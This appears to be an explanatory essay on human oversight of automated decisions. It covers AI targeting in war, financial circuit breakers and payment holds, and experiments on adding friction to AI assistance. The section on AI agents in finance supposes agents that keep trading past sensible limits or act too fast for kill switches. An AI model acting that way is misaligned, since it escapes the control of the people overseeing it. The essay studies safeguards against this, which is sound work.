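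The argument is strong for a deliberate target. A building that has stood in the same place for decades will still be there next week, and the United States had chosen the day of the attack. Another hour of checking might have made the attack slightly less of a surprise, or moved one building to a later wave of strikes. The argument is much weaker for a missile launcher that is preparing to fire, because the enemy controls the timing and delay can kill the people in the missile's path.

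Military planners can strike quickly without rushing the checks on their targets. They can spend months verifying a list and then hit everything on it in a day. Hegseth argues that speed wins in war, and an opening attack on many targets at once can stop an enemy from moving its weapons or leaders, but that is a reason to speed up only the strikes.

The war has not yet shown that a large number of targets brings victory. O'Connor writes that almost nine months after the attack, Iran was still striking American forces and the war had no conclusive outcome. Feldstein argues that leaders confused speed and scale with success. Shanahan suggests that ten well-chosen targets might achieve more than a thousand would. Maven can help a commander decide how to hit a building, but choosing how many buildings to hit is part of deciding whether to strike at all.

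### Can speed spare civilians?

Those who want more AI in targeting can also argue that it could make civilians safer. People make mistakes too, and Shanahan objects to holding machines to a standard that no human analyst meets. Before Maven, drones recorded video that nobody had time to watch. An executive at the satellite company Maxar, quoted by CSIS, estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Some of the images that nobody looks at may show civilian sites, such as playgrounds.

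Minab supports this argument, because the evidence was public and a computer could have found it. A program could compare 1,000 sets of coordinates with online maps in minutes and send anything that looked like a school to an analyst. Shanahan used to say that such tools would give analysts more time to think. He is less sure now, because commanders may use the time saved to demand more targets, as the hospitals in the Chinese chatbot trial seem to have used it to see more patients.

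Older figures also show that a faster system can be less accurate. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions such as poor weather. The software has improved since, but these figures are a reason to test the current version before assuming that it identifies objects better than people do.

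Accuracy per target isn't enough to protect civilians if the number of targets grows. An army that attacks 100 targets a day with a 2 percent error rate makes two mistakes a day. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army attack 1,000 targets a day, the army makes ten. When the number of targets rises tenfold, the error rate has to fall tenfold to keep the number of wrong strikes from rising. A faster campaign may end a war sooner and save lives on both sides, but there is no evidence of this so far from the war with Iran.

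### What the final approval can catch

An officer who approves a target works mostly from its file. The file may show that the weapon is too large for a crowded street, that two reports disagree, or that a claim has no source. With enough time and the confidence to refuse, the officer can stop these strikes. An officer can also object that a lawful strike would be unwise, a judgment that can't be looked up in a database.

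If every document in a file describes a school as a barracks, an officer won't find the mistake by spending more time on the file. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong. For ten of them, the file contains evidence of the mistake, which an officer needs five minutes on average to find. For the other ten, the file contains no sign of the mistake. The table assumes the same kind of search as in the earlier example of ten reviewers. It also assumes that an outside check searches maps and other public records and finds eight of the ten mistakes that can't be found in the files.

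| Time for each target | Wrong targets approved without the outside check | Wrong targets approved with it |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 17.5 | 9.5 |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 2 |

A hurried officer with the outside check does slightly better than an officer who takes more time but doesn't have the check. Results are best with both time and the check, because the check can't detect a contradiction that only a careful reader would notice. Giving the officer more than half an hour improves results very little.

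Checking when somebody last looked at the building can catch some of the hidden mistakes without any outside search. The images behind the Minab strike were reportedly seven years old. An officer who had no reason to suspect a school could still have refused to approve a missile strike based on a picture from 2019. The military could make this a rule and have software reject any deliberate target whose evidence is older than a set number of days. The rule would fail if an analyst glanced at a new picture and still saw the old base, as Shanahan suspects happened. It would therefore help to show the new picture to someone who has not read the old record and ask them what the building is.

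## What delay costs and when a forced pause works: evidence from finance

A military planner can usually check a building again next week, but a trader who waits a minute may miss the price. Stock exchanges and banks therefore automated execution long before language models existed. After some expensive accidents, they began adding deliberate delays, some lasting days and others less than a thousandth of a second.

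### Faster preparation in investment and lending

Investment firms still use AI mainly for preparation. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, notes that trading firms mostly give autonomous AI lower-risk work such as research.

Faster research doesn't always lead to better forecasts. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied financial analysts before and after the data company FactSet added an AI platform to its service in 2023. Analysts who had the platform wrote reports that drew on 40 percent more sources, covered 34 percent more topics and came out sooner. But their forecast errors rose by 59 percent, so an analyst who used to miss a company's earnings by 5 cents a share would now miss by about 8.

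The researchers attribute the larger errors to the new reports' more even mix of good and bad news, which is harder to combine into one number. The errors grew most among analysts who already had a lot to keep track of. The AI apparently gave analysts more to weigh but no more time to do it. This was not a randomised trial, but similar changes did not appear among users of other data services.

In lending, an algorithm has made better judgments than people. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, describes an experiment that randomly assigned car loan applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a default rate 6.8 percent lower. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on the risky, complicated ones, which many banks would reserve for a person. Car loans suit an algorithm,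 though, because they are more common than, for example, loans to open a second bakery, and the lender soon learns which borrowers stop paying.

Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2019) found in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* that lenders with a mostly online process handled mortgage applications about 20 percent faster than others, and that their borrowers did not default more often. The extra time other lenders took apparently did not make their loans safer. Even so, the Financial Stability Board reports in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that banks remain cautious about using AI for core decisions such as lending, partly because they find its reasoning hard to explain.

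### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million by accidentally running a program. The Securities and Exchange Commission describes what happened in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

On July 27, Knight started installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg broke a customer's order into small ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop, without testing the function again. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg.

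At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began emailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the customers' orders. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. On average that morning, Knight took on $2 million of unwanted positions in less than a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders.

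Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. By the time they stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the market opened, Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It held $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

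Knight's staff had 89 minutes before the market opened and another 45 after it, longer than most pauses that exchanges impose. The time did them little good because the system kept running. Over the 45 minutes they spent diagnosing the problem after the opening, the loss averaged about $10 million a minute. They would have done better to disconnect the system first and then look for the cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

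### Checks before an order leaves

American regulators had already written a rule for this kind of accident. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that act before an order reaches an exchange. The controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

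These checks hardly slow trading. A computer compares each order with a few preset limits, and a person gets involved only when the computer blocks an order. The judgment comes earlier, when somebody decides how much the firm can afford to lose.

Knight had some controls of this kind, but none that compared the orders leaving its servers with those that had arrived. Its price cap did not apply to the 212 orders. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market, and it had fixed only the system involved. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule.

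### Five seconds on May 6, 2010

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 involved many firms, and most of their programs worked as their owners intended. At 2:32 that afternoon, a fund manager began selling a large number of E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the manager's program aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the trading volume in the minute before, whatever the price and however fast that meant selling.

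This would have been a reasonable way to avoid flooding the market if high volume had meant plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes and then began to sell them. For the next minute and a half, they mostly passed contracts back and forth among themselves. These trades added to the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster.

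The figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* show how misleading the volume was. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. At 9 percent of total volume, that implies nearly 390,000 contracts changed hands. Buyers who wanted to hold the contracts bought only about 50,000, while sellers of the same kind sold 80,000.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, there was less pressure to sell and more interest in buying. The price steadied and began to rise. The fund manager's program was still selling at 2:51.

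The five-second pause could interrupt the loop in which each burst of trading led to more selling, and give buy orders time to collect, though it was too short for anyone to investigate the crash. One recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, since the price might have recovered anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news, when traders need to work out what something is worth.

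The pause also covered only one market. Many individual shares kept collapsing after 2:45, and some traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 percent away from earlier prices. Cancelling trades lets an exchange be fast and still undo the worst errors, but someone who sold shares after seeing those prices may not get them back.

### Halts that traders can see coming

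A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts activity when a measurement crosses a set limit. After the flash crash, American regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. Under the current version, a share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5 percent either way for most large companies during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

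A pause in trading a single share gives traders enough time to find a typing error or read a company's announcement, but it can also make related investments harder to price. On August 24, 2015, a day of heavy selling, exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders value a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds, which is difficult when some of those shares aren't trading.

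Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all stocks at once. In the United States, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall triggers another halt, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. The index crossed the first limit on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the halt | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
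| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices didn't recover as they had in 2010, and on two of the days they ended far below the level at which trading had stopped. The further falls don't show that the halts failed, because investors had good reasons to think that companies were worth less, and a halt can give people time to find a price even if it is lower. The evidence for or against the halts is weak, since nobody knows how those days would have gone without them.

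The main argument against circuit breakers is that people may rush to sell before one halts trading. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how this could happen in a mathematical model. Investors who might not be able to sell later want to hold less now, so prices fall further and swing more as they near the level that triggers a halt. This makes prices more likely to reach that level, which economists call the magnet effect.

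China seemed to provide an example in January 2016. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 percent. On January 7, the fourth day of the rule, the first halt came at 9:42. Trading resumed at 9:57, and within about two minutes the fall had reached 7 percent. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

The circuit breaker was not the only reason to sell, since investors were also worried about the Chinese economy and the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But it was poorly designed, because once the market reopened, a further fall of only two percentage points would halt trading until the next day. The American limits are six points apart, and on March 16, 2020 the index never reached the second one, ending the day one point short.

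### Delays too short for thought

Some exchanges impose delays that no person could notice. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through about 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person takes roughly 200,000 microseconds to react to a light.

This *speed bump* protects orders whose price is supposed to follow the market. If a share's price rises on another exchange, the delay gives IEX time to update the price of these orders before a fast trader can buy at the old one.

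Who benefits from a speed bump depends on its design. In 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha began delaying orders by a random one to three milliseconds, but exempted certain orders used by traders who post prices for others to accept. These traders could therefore withdraw a price while an incoming order was still being delayed. Chen, Foley and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that this speed bump benefited the exempt traders and raised costs for others in the Canadian market.

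A more thorough remedy is to stop ranking orders by arrival time. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) bases its case for this on price gaps between the E-Mini futures contract in Chicago and a New York fund that follows the same index. The first trader to see a gap can make an almost certain profit. As traders spent heavily on speed between 2005 and 2011, the typical gap shortened from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

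Budish and his co-authors propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which an exchange collects orders for, say, 100 milliseconds and then matches them all at a single price. In continuous trading, a trader who is 0.1 milliseconds faster than another wins every race between them to trade on news. In a 100-millisecond auction, that advantage matters only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds, which happens one time in 1,000. Otherwise both orders arrive in time, and the traders have to compete on price.

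Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, later estimated what the races cost, using London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade and so showed each race's losers as well as its winner. Each large share had about one race a minute, most often lasting 5 to 10 microseconds, and races accounted for about a fifth of all trading. They cost investors roughly half a basis point, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. That is trivial for one person, but it would come to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

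That total extrapolates from a few weeks of trading in London, and the savings from batch auctions are largely untested on big exchanges. Taiwan's exchange, which used to match orders every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020. If these short delays work, they do so by making extreme speed less profitable, not by making anyone think harder.

### Holding a suspicious payment

Banks' payment holds are long enough for them to investigate properly. Most British bank transfers arrive within seconds, which helps criminals who trick people into sending them money (authorised push payment fraud). By the time the victim has doubts, the criminals have often moved the money elsewhere.

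Since October 30, 2024, British banks have been allowed to delay some payments by up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline, the end of the next business day, according to an official memorandum reproduced by Better Regulation. The FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, says a bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* adds that the bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others, such as the police, and must release or refuse the payment as soon as it has done so. It must also tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it.

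A hold therefore falls between authorization and execution, and someone has a specific task to do during it. It also gives the payer time to think without a criminal on the phone insisting that the payment is urgent.

It is hard to establish how much fraud the new holds prevent. They are for payments that the customer ordered, and the available prevention figure is for unauthorised fraud, meaning payments the customer never agreed to, such as purchases with a stolen card. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reports that banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every pound that criminals tried to take. For fraud in payments that customers ordered, the UK Finance press release gives refunds of £354.3 million, or 61 percent of losses, which implies that victims lost about £580 million before refunds.

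Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found that this kind of fraud had fallen. It also found that tighter controls seemed to have made some payments harder to make, but there was limited evidence of serious harm to consumers or businesses more widely. However, it evaluated other policies, mainly a rule that makes banks refund most victims. That rule began three weeks before the holds did, so a fall in fraud after October 2024 could be due to either. The two probably reinforce each other, because a bank that has to refund the victim has a reason to make the phone call.

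Holds also delay honest customers' payments. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments of £2,000 each, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its calls stop half of the frauds. It saves £100,000 and delays 900 honest payments, so the holds are worthwhile if each delay does less than £111 of harm on average. If only 20 of the 1,000 payments were fraudulent, that threshold would fall to about £20. Delaying a birthday present might do less harm than that, but a baker whose deposit arrives after the landlord's deadline could lose the shop. The requirement for reasonable suspicion is therefore as important as the length of the hold.

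### AI agents that trade and pay

An AI agent, a system that takes actions in several steps towards a goal, could make trades or payments without waiting for anyone. In April 2026, Breeden of the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk could grow rapidly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has also asked for further work on agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

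The Bank's main worry about trading is that many agents might respond to the same event in the same way. It is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents lead them to follow one another. Breeden suggests that markets may need something like circuit breakers to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash. She also thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do.

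Others doubt that existing safeguards will work. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the consortium, which advises the Bank, discussed the possibility that agents might act too quickly for people to use kill switches, which shut a system down, or for circuit breakers to contain the damage. Some also asked whether a kill switch might disrupt critical functions. Knight could safely have stopped sending orders, but a bank that shut down the agent handling its payments might leave people unpaid. Adrian (2026) adds that circuit breakers may be less effective in private or fragmented markets, where no single exchange can stop all trading.

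So far, AI agents have mostly recommended purchases that people then made themselves. Companies are now working to automate the purchase too, so that a customer could tell an agent to "refill my fridge". That one instruction would authorize many payments that the customer never sees individually. Breeden regards this kind of consent as one of the biggest open questions for regulators, along with who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

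The most detailed proposals come from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally but cannot bind them. Its June 2026 draft suggested that firms require approval by one or two people for an AI agent's transactions above a certain value. Firms could also deny agents access to payment systems, so that a person has to make each payment. The Board also wanted firms to look for reviewers who approve everything, because they may have stopped checking.

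In October the Board published a stricter final version. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The Board also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents like "synthetic employees", and now warns that they "do not reason like humans". The change is sensible, because an employee told to buy shares all morning would probably question the instruction after the first billion dollars, while an agent might keep buying.

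Limits on the value of each order can miss losses that build up over many small trades. Knight's 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a person who approved only large orders would probably have seen none of them. A firm that lets agents pay or trade also needs a limit on the total, with software that stops the agent when it reaches that limit, and perhaps a limit on how often the agent may act.

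### When a pause helps

The length of a pause determines whether a person can use it at all.

| Slowdown | Typical length | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Speed bump | 350 microseconds | An exchange can update its prices |
| Batch auction | A tenth of a second | Computers compete on price instead of speed |
| E-Mini pause in 2010 | 5 seconds | Orders collect, and a loop between programs can end |
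| Single-share halt | 5 minutes | A trader can check for an error or read an announcement |
| Market-wide halt | 15 minutes | People can reassess prices and find money to buy or to cover losses |
| Payment hold | Up to 4 business days | Bank staff can investigate, and the payer can reconsider |

Only the last three give a human time to think, and thinking helps only if there is something to find out. A bank employee can phone the payer and learn that the supposed landlord is a stranger, but a trader in a 15-minute market-wide halt may learn only that others are frightened too. In the cost-of-waiting model described earlier, a pause that reveals nothing useful adds to the harm from delay without removing any error. It could still help by stopping a loop between machines, but five seconds might be enough for that.

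The harmful activity also has to stop during the pause. Knight's staff investigated while the firm's orders kept going out, and the E-Mini pause did not stop trading in individual shares, which kept falling.

Whether people can anticipate a pause matters most when they gain by acting before it starts. Traders can't act before a speed bump starts, because it applies to every order all day. But when falling prices trigger a halt, everyone can watch the limit approach, and those who sell before it are better off. Wider gaps between the limits reduce this incentive to sell early. So do shorter halts, because being unable to sell for five minutes is less frightening than being unable to sell overnight.

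Criminals can also prepare for payment holds. One who expects the bank to call can tell the victim what to say, or ask for several smaller payments that look less suspicious. If a bank employee only asks whether the payment is genuine, the victim will give the rehearsed answer. Calling the landlord on a number found independently would be more useful, and this is easier during a four-day hold than a four-minute one.

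## Do added pauses make people think? Experiments on friction

A bank employee can use a payment hold to phone the customer. Someone waiting for an AI's advice usually has no one to call, so the wait helps only if they use it to think about the problem. Researchers have tested whether several kinds of friction lead people to do that, and whether they then decide better.

Most of this work builds on an experiment from before ChatGPT. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) addressed the problem that people often accept an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong, and that explaining the suggestion doesn't seem to help. The experiment compared ordinary explanations with cognitive forcing, in which the design forces people to think. According to Communications of the ACM, the participants were 200 people from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. They accepted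 significantly fewer wrong suggestions with cognitive forcing than with ordinary explanations.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. The benefit was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. This weakens the case for using friction to help inattentive reviewers, because the people who gained most were probably already the most willing to think.

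### Fewer accepted mistakes or better decisions?

A loan officer who rejects every AI recommendation avoids all the wrong ones but also rejects all the right ones. An experiment on friction therefore has to count how many wrong recommendations people accept, how many right ones they accept, and how many decisions they get right overall.

Suppose an AI recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loans and is right about 80 of them. The figures below are invented.

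| | Without friction | With friction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (out of 20) | 16 | 10 |
| Right recommendations accepted (out of 80) | 76 | 70 |
| Right decisions (out of 100) | 80 | 80 |

Friction cut the officer's overreliance by more than a third, but the officer also rejected six more good recommendations. So the bank made as many mistakes as before and took longer to decide, which a researcher who measured only overreliance would miss.

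The result is worse when there are more than two options, because someone who rejects a wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one. If only half of the rejected wrong suggestions led to the right answer, friction would reduce right decisions from 78 to 75.

### Answering before the AI

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to write eight short answers each to essay questions. Each person wrote one answer alone, one with an ordinary chatbot, and six with chatbots that each added a different obstacle to every exchange.

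One of these chatbots made people draft their own reply to a question before it answered. They rated their sense of ownership of the result at about 3 on a five-point scale, compared with 2 for the ordinary chatbot. But this was the only obstacle that did not improve recall when Chen and Gero later asked people to reproduce what they had written. The chatbot also commented on each draft and built on it, so people did not get an independent second opinion.

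*Who Thinks First* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies on the timing of AI help. In a 2025 experiment by Qin and colleagues, writers had more original ideas if they worked alone before using a language model. Zhi, Kumar and Lee found that early access to a model helped people think critically when they were short of time, but could hinder them when they had enough.

Making people answer first may therefore work better for a loan officer with plenty of time than for one with fifty files to finish, although the hurried officer is more likely to miss a mistake. In the clinical trials described earlier, doctors who answered first rarely gave up a correct diagnosis, but they also kept many wrong ones.

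### Waiting for the answer

A delay is the simplest friction to build. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each reply. Half the participants created things, such as a slogan, and the other half gave advice, for example by improving an email to a friend considering a career change.

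The delay had no measurable effect on how people worked. However long they waited, they sent about six prompts when creating something and about five when giving advice, and they copied the chatbot's text about equally often. With that many prompts, the longest delay added up to nearly two minutes per person.

The delay did affect what people thought of the chatbot. All the groups used the same model, but those who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated its replies as more thoughtful than those who waited 2 seconds did (about 6.1 against 5.8 on a seven-point scale). Of the 140 people who noticed a delay and commented on it, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five described using the time themselves, for instance to plan their next question.

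A pause meant to encourage criticism could therefore leave people more impressed. However, trustworthiness ratings did not change, and the experiment did not measure whether people caught mistakes. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which well-explained delays helped people tell good advice from bad. The effect of a delay may depend on whether people know its purpose.

One of Chen and Gero's chatbots limited reading time instead. People had to slide a control to see its reply, which disappeared again after 15 seconds. Some adapted by asking for replies short enough to read in that time, which is sensible but has little to do with thinking harder about the question.

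### Help on request

Software can also show its advice only when someone asks for it. This slows people down compared with advice that always appears, but asking takes only a click.

The best evidence on this comes from chess clubs. *Research platform overview* (Poulidis) describes a 12-week experiment in which everyone trained with the same app and received the same automatic tips, but one group could also ask the app for a solution at any time. According to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 participants had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. Players who could ask for solutions improved by 30 percent, while those who got only the automatic tips improved by 64 percent, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

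The players who could ask for help knew they were relying on the AI too much, but they used it more and more over the weeks. They would presumably have done better if the app had decided when to help them.

*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a logic task. People who often asked an AI for help developed less skill than comparable people, while those who asked only occasionally did about as well as people without AI. The frequent askers may have developed less skill because they found the task harder. That explanation is less plausible for the chess clubs, where the researchers decided who could ask.

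Both experiments measured what people learned, not how well they decided with the AI's help. The loss might not matter to a bank that never expects its officers to work without AI, but it should matter if the bank wants them to notice the AI's mistakes, because they need the skill to do so.

### Questions instead of answers

Another of Chen and Gero's chatbots responded only with questions, such as whether the writer had considered an objection. People later recalled 78 percent of what they had written with it, compared with 38 percent for the ordinary chatbot. They also took almost twice as long, about six minutes instead of three. One participant, who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts, found the constant questions frustrating.

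People who wrote without any AI remembered even more (88 percent), felt the most ownership, and finished faster on average than with any of the six obstacles. Someone who cares only about those results would do better to turn the chatbot off. The experiment did not test whether their writing was also better.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions on a task closer to reviewing an AI's work. They gave 214 people five writing jobs, such as analysing product reviews or tidying meeting minutes. For each job, an AI presented a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step. People judged whether the work was ready to use, went through one of four procedures, then judged it again and wrote feedback.

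One group only clicked "Proceed". A second had to state the assumptions behind a step in the plan, a third considered what would happen if the most important step failed, and a fourth answered both kinds of question.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who imagined a failure accepted the most. Those two groups differed by a statistically significant amount, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. Their raw results support that only in comparison with the question about failure, which may have increased overreliance.

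Even this is uncertain. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those who looked for assumptions had less than half the "Proceed" group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The adjusted results also suggest that flawed drafts were easier to judge than sound ones, but the raw results show the opposite. This may be because the analysis swapped right and wrong answers by mistake. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence on either question.

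It is still a useful model for other researchers because it counted all three outcomes. The people who looked for assumptions did not reject more of the sound drafts, so there was no sign of the loss shown in the loan example. In separate interviews with 12 people, Ghosh and colleagues also found that a question often prompted people to return to source documents they had skipped.

### Access that opens after some work

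A timer can't detect whether anyone is thinking, so Su and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an assistant that began as a tutor. It would write text only after another AI confirmed that the user's essay contained a position and at least one argument for it.

In their experiment, 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day working week. One group had no AI, a second had a chatbot that would write for them from the start, and a third had the assistant that unlocked after they had done some work. A fourth group had the same assistant, but it unlocked on a timer set to match when the third group had unlocked theirs. Everyone then checked, without AI help, eight AI-written passages on the same subject, half of which were flawed.

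| Access to AI writing | Minutes spent on the essay | Minutes spent checking | Share of essay matching the AI's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 21.0 | – |
| From the start | 23.3 | 22.2 | 47% |
| After a matched time | 27.6 | 20.3 | 25% |
| After some work | 28.0 | 17.4 | 27% |

People who had to work first took almost five minutes less to check the passages than people with the ordinary chatbot, but they were no more accurate. Every group judged between 62 and 66 percent of the passages correctly, and the differences could be due to chance. When people who had worked first found an error, they identified its type correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the chatbot group, but the gain across all the flawed passages was not significant.

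Both groups also spent about 45 minutes in total, so the design shifted time from checking to writing the essay without saving any overall. That could still suit a bank that wants its analysts to understand a file before they read an AI's output on it.

Su and colleagues suggest that early work on the essay gave people the understanding they later needed for checking. But the people without AI did all the work themselves and still took 21 minutes to check. The tutoring may have mattered more, since people who had to unlock the assistant sent it an average of 7.7 messages, most while it was acting as a tutor, compared with 3.4 in the chatbot group.

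The timer was enough to reduce copying, since both delayed groups used about half as much of the AI's text as the chatbot group. But it was a poor measure of how much work people had done. Of the 60 people whose timer ran out before they submitted an essay, 38 had not yet written a position and an argument, including 16 who had written nothing. People who unlocked the assistant by working checked the passages nearly three minutes faster than the timer group. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers recruited the timer group separately and a software fault kept 14 of its members from getting access.

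### "Pay attention" or "play this move"

An AI can also flag an important decision without recommending a choice. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players, including 36 titled masters, from 55 countries. In some games, an AI showed the best move at critical moments. In others, it only flagged the moment as critical. The players also played games without help.

When the AI gave players the move, they did best at the critical moment, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the following moves, which they played without advice. When the AI only told them to pay attention, their choice at the critical moment improved less, but they also played better afterwards.

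Laziness is one explanation. A participant quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, by Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, points to another. The best move for a strong program depends on strong moves afterwards, which a person may not find. A player who follows such advice can end up in a good position without knowing how to play it.

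The two explanations call for different remedies. If players stop thinking, a designer might withhold the move. If the position is too hard for them, it would help to recommend a slightly weaker move that they can follow up. A loan officer who accepts an AI's unusual repayment plan could face the same difficulty when the baker asks to change it, because the officer doesn't know why the plan has those terms.

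The experiment does not clearly favor withholding advice. Both kinds of help were better than none, but even expert players benefited only a little over 70 percent as much from attention signals as from being shown the moves, and weaker players benefited less. Poulidis and colleagues would still give direct instructions to a pilot about to collide with another aircraft, who has no time to think.

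### Getting past the obstacle

The most obvious objection to friction is that people will wait it out or find a way around it. Tan and colleagues' results support this objection, as do the blank pages in the timer group. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots required prompts of at least 20 words. One participant padded ordinary requests with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the AI had written earlier.

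The people who most need friction may also resist it most. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (*Drag or Traction*, 2026) watched six designers use an AI that put obstacles in their way, such as revealing its ideas slowly. Some designers came up with their own ideas while they waited. Another, who had copied the AI's text word for word when there was no obstacle, called the friction "just annoying" and wanted to move on. Six people are too few to show how common either reaction is, but the pattern fits the earlier finding about people who enjoy thinking.

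Designers can require evidence of work instead of time, as Su and colleagues did. That makes cheating harder, though not impossible. Their software blocked people from pasting in text from other programs, but an office worker could have a different chatbot write the required position and argument. The requirement also kept nine of the 107 participants from ever unlocking the assistant's writing.

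A better response is to make the work useful to the person doing it. Few loan officers want to write a paragraph for a machine, but many would check the one figure a loan depends on if the software took them to the right page.

### Short tasks and long habits

Most participants in these experiments were recruited online for about an hour or less and had little to lose by accepting a bad draft. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it doesn't show that a loan officer would react the same way. An officer has more reason to think carefully than someone writing about a four-day week for $30, and also more reason to hurry. The chess players are a partial exception, because they were using a skill they had practised for years.

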